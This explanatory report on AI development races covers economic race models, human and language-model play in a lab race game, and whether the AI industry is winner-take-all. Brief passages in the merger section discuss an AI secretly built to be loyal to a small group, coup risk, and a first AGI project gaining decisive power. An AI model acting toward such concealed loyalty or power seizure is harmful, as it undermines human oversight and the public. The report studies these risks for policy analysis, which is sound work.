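These figures use Polborn's full condition for an equilibrium. A shorter formula in the paper gives a steeper fall, to 21% instead of 34% for ten players in the right-hand column, but it considers only small changes in recklessness. A player with nine rivals can gain from a large increase in recklessness even when a small one isn't worthwhile. Under the full condition, the number of players matters much less than how decisive the contest is.

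The result also assumes that the player who values winning most stays the same when others join, and that player alone sets the level for everybody. In practice, the newcomer may be the one who values winning most. If a third player joins two others and values the prize twice as much as they do, the risk in the left-hand column rises from 6.7% to 11%.

Polborn's model also assumes that restraint uses no resources and that a rival's entry shrinks nobody's budget. It therefore leaves out the main harm that extra firms do in the 2026 model. Neither assumption fits AI companies perfectly, but their safety work does compete for processors and staff.

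### What a month's delay has to achieve

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan assumes that every lab has its own computing power, so a new lab doesn't reduce what the others have. The model covers a "takeoff", the period from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Compute doubles every six months, and better AI makes research faster.

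Danger comes both from having capable systems and from quickly making them more capable. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers and builds up over time, so a lab that goes slower knows more when it reaches each new level of capability. But it also spends longer with systems that are already dangerous. With Gan's numbers, the added knowledge reduces danger more than the longer exposure increases it. If safety research produced no knowledge, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

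Gan measures the benefit of delay as the drop in cumulative hazard (the total over the whole takeoff) if every lab took a month longer. The hurdle is the smallest drop that would make a lab accept the extra month.

Suppose three labs are level and one of them considers arriving a month later. Its own system accounts for a third of the danger, so acting alone it achieves only a third of the fall. The delay costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff through discounting and another 2.5% through worse odds of winning. A third of the fall must therefore be worth at least 2.75%, which means that the whole fall must be at least 8.25%. In general, the hurdle for N labs is

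Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the decisiveness of the contest, and π is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner as a prize. It has three parts:

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Size per month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25% |
| Hazard that falls on the other labs | (N − 1)r | 0.50% |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5% |

A common rule delays every lab equally, so it doesn't change any lab's odds of winning, and the labs take into account all of the hazard they share. The only remaining loss is from the delay itself. Labs that decide together accept a month's delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%, while a racing lab requires a reduction 33 times as large.

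The race is only partly winner-take-all, with half of the industry's value going to the winner and the other half split equally among the labs. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5, so a lab that arrives a year before two rivals who are tied with each other wins 55% of the time.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

With three labs, these hurdles lead to very different outcomes:

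| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Separate choices, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

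Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the original risk and the risk under the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The contest's share, averaged over both orders, is 65%.

The order matters because the two problems multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard treats every gain from speed, including better odds of winning, as if it were three times as large. Labs race at 50% only when both problems are present.

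Gan took the hypothetical inputs (the 18 months, the 75% risk at full speed and the three companies) from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 policy proposal that uses them "for the sake of example". If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the contest's share falls to 69% when the contest is removed first, 20% when it is removed second and 44% on average.

The size of the contest part is also less informative than it looks, because it follows from how Gan set κ. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and chose κ to produce that result. At that speed, a month's delay is worth 8.3%, of which discounting and the uncounted hazard together explain 0.75%. The contest part is, by construction, the remainder. If labs go fast for a reason the model omits, such as the revenue a better AI model earns this year, the contest part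 includes that effect too.

One such reason could be that developers think the danger is small. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, discounting and the uncounted hazard are enough to push labs past the 50% mark without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%, though these weren't for a takeoff at full speed, which should be riskier. The model shows that a contest could drive a dangerous race among labs that know how dangerous it is, but it can't show that a contest is driving the present race.

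The common rule in the table also comes close to halting capability research. With only 0.06% of compute going to that research, labs make progress mostly because their total compute keeps doubling, growing almost 3,000-fold over 69 months. A rule that allows only a year's delay leaves the risk at 47%. If every lab had to put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, with no common rule on research, racing labs would take compute from customers and raise capability research to 75%, and the risk would still be 53.6%. Adding a common rule on research would lower it to 4.1%.

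### Adding a fourth lab

Gan's hurdle rises with the number of labs, from 5.0% for two to 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Two labs devote 11% of their compute to capability research and run a 53% risk. Four or five labs devote 95%, the model's maximum, and run an 81% risk.

This calculation holds the industry's total danger fixed at any given speed, so each new lab makes every lab responsible for a smaller part of it. If each new lab instead adds a system as dangerous as the existing ones, the hurdle is highest with three labs, at 8.3%, and falls to 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. It falls because the prize is spread over more contenders, so each lab gains less from a month's lead. In the cases that Gan calculated, the total risk still rises with each lab from one to five because there are more dangerous systems, even when each lab becomes more careful.

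As in Polborn's model, decisiveness matters at least as much as the number of competitors. With three labs, halving κ lowers the risk from 75% to 49%, a slightly larger reduction than removing one lab would bring. If second place pays well in the AI industry, a race among many companies may be less dangerous than a winner-take-all race between two.

### If every finding were public

Gan also considers labs that publish every capability finding immediately. They then all work from the same frontier and finish at the same time, so there is no race because a lab can't improve its odds by working faster.

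Sharing a frontier also removes the hazard that labs would otherwise leave uncounted. When a lab with a private frontier speeds up by a month, it gains the whole month but adds only a third of the danger that the industry would add by speeding up as much. On a shared frontier, one lab's extra research brings forward everyone's arrival and raises the danger for everyone, so any time the lab saves comes with the full added danger. Each lab therefore prefers the pace that a common rule would set.

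Real open releases fall well short of this. Most are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and come out after closed models of similar ability. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3 and 177 days for Amazon Ergo. With Gan's numbers, a lab that keeps a four-month lead over two rivals wins about 40% of the time instead of a third, so a good part of the competition remains.

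These lags also aren't evidence that leading labs publish their work late. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four highest-scoring models on 1 September were all closed. Open releases bring other developers closer to the frontier, but the leaders can still compete for it with private research. Open releases also don't reveal everything about how a model works. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

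Gan also notes that the model leaves out foreign rivals, who would have access to published findings too. Criminals and terrorists would also have access to them. Complete and immediate publication would end the contest, but it would also give up any chance of keeping a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it.

### Would fewer developers be safer?

Merging all rival labs into one could make the race less dangerous, but merging only some of them may not. In Gan's formula, a single lab has a hurdle of r, the same as under a common rule. In Polborn's model, going from five players to two raises the risk slightly, and only going from two to one ends the race. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, and the UChicago Harris article adds that a cautious public project could make private competitors more careful as well.

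Even a sole developer would have too little reason to prevent harm to the public, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes as a market failure. A merger would not fix this problem, and it would remove whatever pressure customers could apply by switching to a competitor.

That pressure can be strong when customers notice the failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Each agency bears the cost of its own chatbot's mistakes, so a safer chatbot saves it money and lets it take business from the others. The agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. The provider, which has no competitor in the model, may spend too little because the agencies keep part of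 the benefit of its spending.

Labs in Gan's model also compete to take business from rivals, but they do it by arriving early, while Tsoy's agencies do it partly by being safe. Tsoy covers only everyday errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophes, which give customers no chance to learn from experience and switch.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that merging the Western projects would probably reduce racing among them, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could restrain several projects without a merger. A merger would also end the rivalry that leads developers to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research so that they look more responsible than the others. The larger objection is that a merger would concentrate power.

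However, a merger would give one organisation far more power than any developer has now. It would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have worse access to them. Fewer independent experts could expose wrongdoing, such as an AI secretly built to be loyal to a small group, and the risk of a coup would rise. The project's founders could add checks and balances, but a powerful organisation might later drop them, whereas a company has to respond to its competitors to survive. A single American project might also prompt China to speed up. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very unclear.

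Keeping several developers in the race doesn't guarantee that power stays divided. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which AI improves so fast that the first project to reach AGI determines what happens next and can choose whether to share its power. Having several competitors protects against this only if none gets far enough ahead. But many of the models predict the deepest cuts to safety when the race is close.

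These models support a common rule more strongly than a merger. The labs in Gan's model go too fast because each chooses its speed separately. A rule that binds all three would slow them as much as a merger would, and it would leave three companies to check each other. Merging would be better only if nobody could enforce such a rule.

Competition law complicates both mergers and cooperation on safety. It is partly meant to prevent the concentration of power that a merger would bring. But according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the threat of antitrust scrutiny may also deter leading labs from cooperating on safety. Gan argues for treating agreements on the pace of research or on safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting the first kind would be harmless.

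## What do people and AI models do when they play such a race?

People who are slightly behind in a contest often, but not always, take more risk, as some models of these races predict. In an experiment built to resemble an AI race, participants responded more clearly to their rival's last choice than to their own position. Language models that played the same game differed too much for any single pattern to describe them.

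The theoretical models assume that developers judge their chances correctly and act on that judgment. Nobody can rerun a real AI race to check this, so the evidence comes from sports and simple games.

### Risk-taking by rank

Risk-taking is unusually easy to see in weightlifting because athletes announce each weight before they try to lift it. An athlete gets three attempts at each of two lifts, and the heaviest successful attempt at each counts towards the final score. A heavier weight would add more to the score, but the athlete is more likely to fail.

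Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used records of 41,550 attempts by 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. In their strictest analysis, they compared each athlete's announcements at different points in the same competition, so differences in strength between athletes can't explain the result.

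Athletes announced heavier weights as their rank dropped from first place to sixth, and lighter ones as it dropped further. An athlete in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than when leading, half the usual increase between attempts. The difference in announced weight from the leader disappeared between eleventh and seventeenth place, depending on the estimation method. This fits the theory that a competitor gambles when the leader is within reach and stops gambling when the gap is too large.

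The prizes seem to matter too. Neighbouring places differed most between first and second and between third and fourth, where a medal is at stake. Athletes also announced 1.2 kg more than usual when the rival above was close and the rival below was far, and 1.2 kg less in the opposite case.

The extra risk was modest, though. Each additional kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so an extra 1.8 kg lowered it by about two points. At any given weight, an athlete was also about ten percentage points less likely to succeed when in first place than when in sixth, and Genakos and Pagliero think psychological pressure is the most likely reason. The race models leave out this effect, since a leader in them becomes less safe only by choosing to.

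Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied two players who choose at the same time between a safe and a risky strategy. In their model, the best choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two risky strategies tend to succeed and fail together, so being behind isn't always a reason to gamble.

An example with invented numbers shows why. The leader is 2 points ahead, and a gamble adds or subtracts 3 points depending on a coin toss. If only the trailing player gambles, it wins half the time. If both gamble, the trailing player wins a quarter of the time on separate tosses and never on the same toss. A trailing player that expects the leader to gamble therefore does better by playing safe, because it then wins whenever the leader's gamble fails, which is half the time. With a 4-point lead, the leader is certain to win by playing safe.

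Participants in Nieken and Sliwka's laboratory experiment mostly behaved as the theoretical model predicted. AI companies that all bet on enlarging the same kind of AI model are in some ways like players betting on the same coin toss, so a trailing company would find it harder to gain by taking the leader's gamble.

*Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* found no support in professional football for the prediction that a team that is behind after the first of two matches will take more risk in the second because it has nothing to lose. It also found no support for the prediction that leaders try harder or sabotage their rivals. Like the earlier version of the study, *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments* (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, 2013), it used pairs of matches between the same two teams, with the order of the matches left to chance.

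### An AI race in the laboratory

None of these contests makes players choose between speed and safety. Fernández Domingos and Han tested that choice in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They recruited participants online and analysed the decisions of 338 of them. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant.

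In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Players also earned a little in each round. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore earned a player 1.4 units more in that round than choosing Safe, whatever the rival did.

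At the end of the race, a winner, or either player after a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback. A loser faced no risk of a setback and kept what it had earned in each round.

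The table shows what a player could expect to earn, in units, if both players made one choice and kept to it throughout the race:

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

With a maximum of 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. With a maximum of 60% or 90%, each player does best by matching its rival, so the game has two equilibria, like a stag hunt. This simplified game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum is between about 13% and 51%, and no group played with a maximum in that range.

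### More danger, same behaviour

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a participant's general appetite for risk, which they measured beforehand by offering a choice of six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices.

The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played. When the maximum risk was 90%, a winner choosing Unsafe that often had about an even chance of losing everything. One possible explanation for the lack of difference between the levels is that the payoffs at both make matching the rival the best simple reply, so participants' choices may depend more on what they expect the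 rival to do than on the size of the risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a 10% maximum later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant if every participant counts as independent, but not in a regression that treats the two members of a pair as linked and adjusts for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk. The groups also played at different times, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that people respond to the level of risk.

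### Copying the rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that participants made from the second round on. Such exploratory findings need more caution than registered ones, because researchers who try many comparisons will find some patterns by chance.

Participants copied their rivals, which was the clearest pattern in the results. If a participant had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice in the same round multiplied the odds that the participant would choose Unsafe next by about 1.8 (a coefficient of about 0.6). For a participant who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that means choosing it about 65% of the time. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

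The copying effect is weaker in the type of analysis the researchers preregistered, which gives each pair its own underlying tendency to choose Unsafe. The coefficient is 0.28 and just misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying could therefore come from pairs in which both players happened to favor Unsafe. But this analysis may also hide some real copying, because a pair whose players copied each other into choosing Unsafe early on would look like a pair that favored it from the start.

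Most of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, trained a program to predict each participant's next choice from both players' last choices, the gap between the players, the maximum risk and the round number. The program relied most on the rival's last choice. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to Safe and Unsafe choices, was only 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

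### Does falling behind make people less careful?

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker than the evidence for copying. In the fullest regression by Fernández Domingos and Han, a player that was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe. Each step of lead lowers the odds by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296), but the effect is barely significant (p = 0.048). It is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice (coefficient −0.238, p = 0.113), or in the registered type of analysis (p = 0.064).

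The effect changes direction after a player's own Unsafe choice. Adding up the coefficients of the fullest regression gives:

| What the players chose in the last round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

The effect of position depends significantly on the player's own last choice (p = 0.011), but this doesn't prove that either positive figure differs from zero. Participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, so the first row applies to a minority of decisions. When the regression estimates one effect of position for all situations, players that are ahead appear slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but that result isn't significant at the 5% level.

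The effect of a player's position is hard to measure partly because position depends entirely on past choices. Both players complete the same number of rounds, and each Unsafe choice adds half a step, so a player is one step ahead only if it has chosen Unsafe two more times than its rival. Bold players therefore tend to be ahead and to keep choosing Unsafe, which can hide any tendency for a lead to make players more cautious. Including the first-round choice in the analysis partly accounts for differences in boldness, which may be why the effect of position then looks stronger.

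Pham and colleagues report that winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points. This follows from the same arithmetic, because under the rules the player with more Unsafe choices always wins. The difference is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that falling behind makes people less careful.

Even if participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often, they may not have been trying to catch up. A player that expects to lose can choose Unsafe for the extra 1.4 units and face no setback. For a player that expects to win a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, one more Unsafe choice adds almost seven percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100 units. Unlike a losing player in the game, a real developer that is far behind can still cause harm and suffer the consequences.

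A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start, so that their position didn't depend on how bold they were. It would also pay the same amount for Safe and Unsafe rounds, so that players had no reason to choose Unsafe except to win.

### Four ways to play

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han modelled a population of players that use one of four strategies:

- **Always Safe** chooses Safe in every round.
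- **Always Unsafe** chooses Unsafe in every round.
- **Conditionally Safe** starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last choice.
- **Conditionally Antisocial Safe** starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last choice.

Players tend to switch to strategies that earn more, and they occasionally switch at random. Han and co-authors' earlier evolutionary models of AI races often left out the strategy that starts with Unsafe and then copies.

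In this model, two players that always choose Safe are never in equilibrium, because either could do better by choosing Unsafe once, then returning to Safe and finishing half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that single Unsafe choice carries a 10% chance of a setback and gives an expected payoff of about 99 units, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, players in equilibrium choose Unsafe in every round, either by always choosing it or by starting with it and then copying each other. When the maximum is 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to be Conditionally Safe. A Conditionally Safe player who meets an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind for the rest of the race. It gives up the prize but avoids a setback, which is the better outcome when winning is so dangerous.

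The model fits the data only loosely. If players respond strongly to payoffs, it predicts that they choose Unsafe 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. Participants chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han got closer to these figures by assuming that players hardly respond to payoffs. In that version, a player that compares its strategy with one earning 50 units more (half the prize) switches 62% of the time, compared with 50% if it ignored payoffs altogether. They also chose the four strategies after seeing how people had played, so the model offers a possible explanation of the results but doesn't test it.

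### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported how seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the two-player game. Each model played against a copy of itself. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds, and which information best predicted its choices:

| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
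| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No single factor stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% | Maximum risk for two, rival's last choice for one |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but in a different pattern. GPT-5-nano mostly chose Safe at every level of risk. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, from 100% of the time when the maximum risk was 10% to 54% when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. This is roughly the strategy that would earn a pair the most if each player could count on the other to follow it too.

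People also varied much more than copies of any one model. A program that grouped similar sequences of play found eleven patterns. The human participants showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences belonged to three.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, but only with GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. In some of these races, the prompt described the company's executive as a cautious person or a risk-taker. Position had different effects depending on the model and the prompt:

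| Model and prompt | Unsafe when leading | Unsafe in the middle | Unsafe when last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, described as a risk-taker | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 84% | 85% | 87% |

Without a description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was behind. With the risk-taking description, it chose Unsafe more often when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurs because players that often choose Unsafe move into the lead, an effect that also complicates the human results. For GPT-5.4-nano, being ahead or behind made little difference.

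The number of players had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The payoffs for each round changed with the number of players, and each combination of model, risk and group size was tested in only ten races, so these figures are weak evidence of how an extra competitor affects safety choices.

The description in the prompt affected how the models played far more than their position in the race did. In the models that Pham and colleagues tested with the full range of descriptions, switching from the most cautious description to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. But that measure isn't equivalent to the description, which works as an instruction to the model about how bold to be. The human participants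 received no such instruction.

A language model can also make plausible choices without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested the understanding of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always got the payoffs for a single round right. But it worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time, the state after the next move 22% and the expected payoff 17%. The other models, particularly the larger ones, may do better, but Pham and colleagues didn't give them this test, and the models' choices alone can't show how well they understood the race.

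Qwen2.5-7B's choices also depended on the story used to present the game. When the prompt described a technology race, the model chose Safe every time at all three levels of risk. With other stories and the same rules, it chose Unsafe in up to a third of decisions.

### From players to companies

A game can show that an incentive is enough to change what people do, but not how large the effect would be in a company. The participants decided alone, within two minutes a round, for a prize of £2. A company's decision about safety involves many people and can take months, and customers, investors, lawyers and regulators can all influence it. Larger stakes don't necessarily remove the effects of competition, since weightlifters responded to their rank even when medals and careers were at stake.

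The experiment also can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from the race itself, because Fernández Domingos and Han had no comparison group that played without a rival or without a prize for finishing first. Participants could have chosen Unsafe just for the extra 1.4 units in each round.

The experiment also does not test whether the risk of a shared disaster restrains a race. A player's setback did not reduce its rival's earnings, whereas a disaster in most of the race models harms rivals too. A test would need Unsafe choices by either player to put both players' earnings at risk.

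After every round, the participants saw their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk, whereas an AI company sees its rivals' products but little of their safety work. A company may therefore cut safety because it wrongly believes a rival has done so, or fail to notice when a rival shows restraint. Participants were more likely to return to Safe after their rival had chosen it, so copying can also make a race safer when players can see each other's choices.

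The results from language models are even harder to apply to companies. They would matter most if a company let a model make such decisions, and even then they would hold only for the models that Pham and colleagues tested and for prompts similar to theirs.

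## Does only the leader gain in today's AI industry?

As of late 2026, the leader is not the only company earning large sums from AI sales. Customers move between companies, and a lead in capability rarely lasts more than a few months. The case for calling the industry winner-take-all depends mainly on AI becoming good enough at AI research to turn a short lead into a lasting one, which hasn't happened yet.

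Even in a huge market, the prize for leading is large only if the leader ends up much better off than the company behind it. The leader could gain that advantage by taking most of the customers, by attracting most of the investment, staff and compute, or by using its own AI to pull further ahead.

### Sales and market share

A few companies often dominate a software market. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so the best one can serve everybody, and customers who have built their work around it are reluctant to leave. AI models fit this pattern less well because every answer uses processor time. A leader that runs short of processors has to ration its product or charge more, which leaves business for its rivals.

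Anthropic's growth shows how much a company can gain when customers prefer its product. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's IPO prospectus that revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). PitchBook's investor note *Anthropic* (2026) puts its share of enterprise coding at 54% and argues that this position will outlast any lead on benchmarks. Firms have built its coding tool into their software pipelines and compliance procedures, so they can't replace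 it just by switching models.

But Anthropic came from behind, which would have been hard if customers were locked in to OpenAI. OpenAI has since regained ground. Forlini reported in October that software engineers were turning to its models after a series of price cuts, while Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%.

Anthropic's contracts also make it easy for customers to leave. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut their use or quit with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to pay about $10.8 billion that Anthropic had not yet earned, less than its revenue for that quarter. The company now offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend, which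 would make its market share harder for rivals to take.

Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. A price war lowers the leader's profit, but it doesn't necessarily shrink the prize for winning, which is the difference between the leader's profit and its rival's. If the leader's profit falls from 60 to 40 and its rival's from 40 to 20, the difference is still 20.

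### How long first place lasts

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the top spot between February 2024 and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days. Some of these changes in the lead are smaller than the index's margin of error.

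Companies hold the lead for longer than models do, because a company often beats its own record. On Epoch AI's scores, four successive OpenAI models kept the company in first place from April to November 2025. Globaia, which charts the same data, counts 12 changes in the leading company since GPT-4's release. All of them came after GPT-4 lost the lead in February 2024, so a different company has taken first place roughly every three months since then.

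The latest change was quicker. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of normal progress. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. OpenAI can't have made four months of progress in eight days, so its model must have been nearly ready when Anthropic's came out. A lead on the index therefore partly reflects who released a model most recently.

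Two models that tie on the index can also perform differently on other tasks. When Epoch AI graded both models on tasks from its own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

Open-weight models also reduce the prize, because once anyone can download a model as good as the leader's, the leader can no longer charge much for that level of ability. Estimates of how long this takes depend on the measure. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, up from three in an earlier analysis, counting an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average difference of 8 points suggests a lag of about seven months, at a rate of progress of 14 points a year.

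Open models show a similar lag in computer security. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported an estimate by a UK government institute, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists another from October. *How far behind are open models?* reports the longest lags and separates public benchmarks from private ones.

| What the comparison covers | Lag of the best open-weight models |
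|---|---|
| General ability, lenient test (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| General ability, stricter test (Epoch AI) | 6 months |
| Computer security, August 2026 (Semafor) | 4 to 7 months |
| Computer security, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, since developers can tune a model to tests they can see. This is also a reason for caution about the strongest claims for open models. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks it had chosen. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

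All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition, so the true lag may be longer. If a company finishes its models three months before releasing them and open developers release theirs at once, a measured lag of four months means a true lag of seven. If two companies both hold models back, the gap between their best models could be larger or smaller than the gap between their released ones.

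### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can then skip most of the expensive trial and error that the stronger model's developer needed to find out what kind of reasoning works.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same mid-sized model. The model solved 47% of the problems from a US mathematics competition after learning by trial and error, and about 73% after learning from the answers of DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but a company can do the same with any rival's model whose answers it can obtain.

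Distillation reduces the reward for leading because the leader has less time to profit from its advantage and the trailing developer spends less on catching up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader earns an extra 10 a month until another developer matches its model. A 12-month lead is then worth 120, and a four-month lead is worth 40. If copying also saves the trailing developer 20 in research costs, a leader with a four-month lead ends up only 20 better off for having gone first.

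Training on another model's answers is a better way to catch up than to overtake, since the answers show little beyond what that model can already do. It also requires access to the other model, which its developer can limit by blocking suspicious accounts, keeping its best model unreleased or hiding the model's reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 model in 2024 and cited competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Mills reported in September 2026 that leading models were revealing less about how they reach their answers. Hiding the reasoning protects a developer's lead, but it also deprives outside safety testers of information they could have used.

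The lags in the table don't show how much of the catching up comes from distillation rather than published research or the trailing developers' own work. Whatever the cause, safety work doesn't necessarily spread along with capability. Semafor points out that users can remove the guardrails from open-weight models.

### Investment, staff and compute

A small lead in capability could also grow by itself. The leader attracts investors, buys more processors with their money, and trains a better model, which attracts more investors. Researchers may prefer to work where the best models and most processors are. If this loop were strong enough, a company that fell slightly behind would soon be unable to afford to compete.

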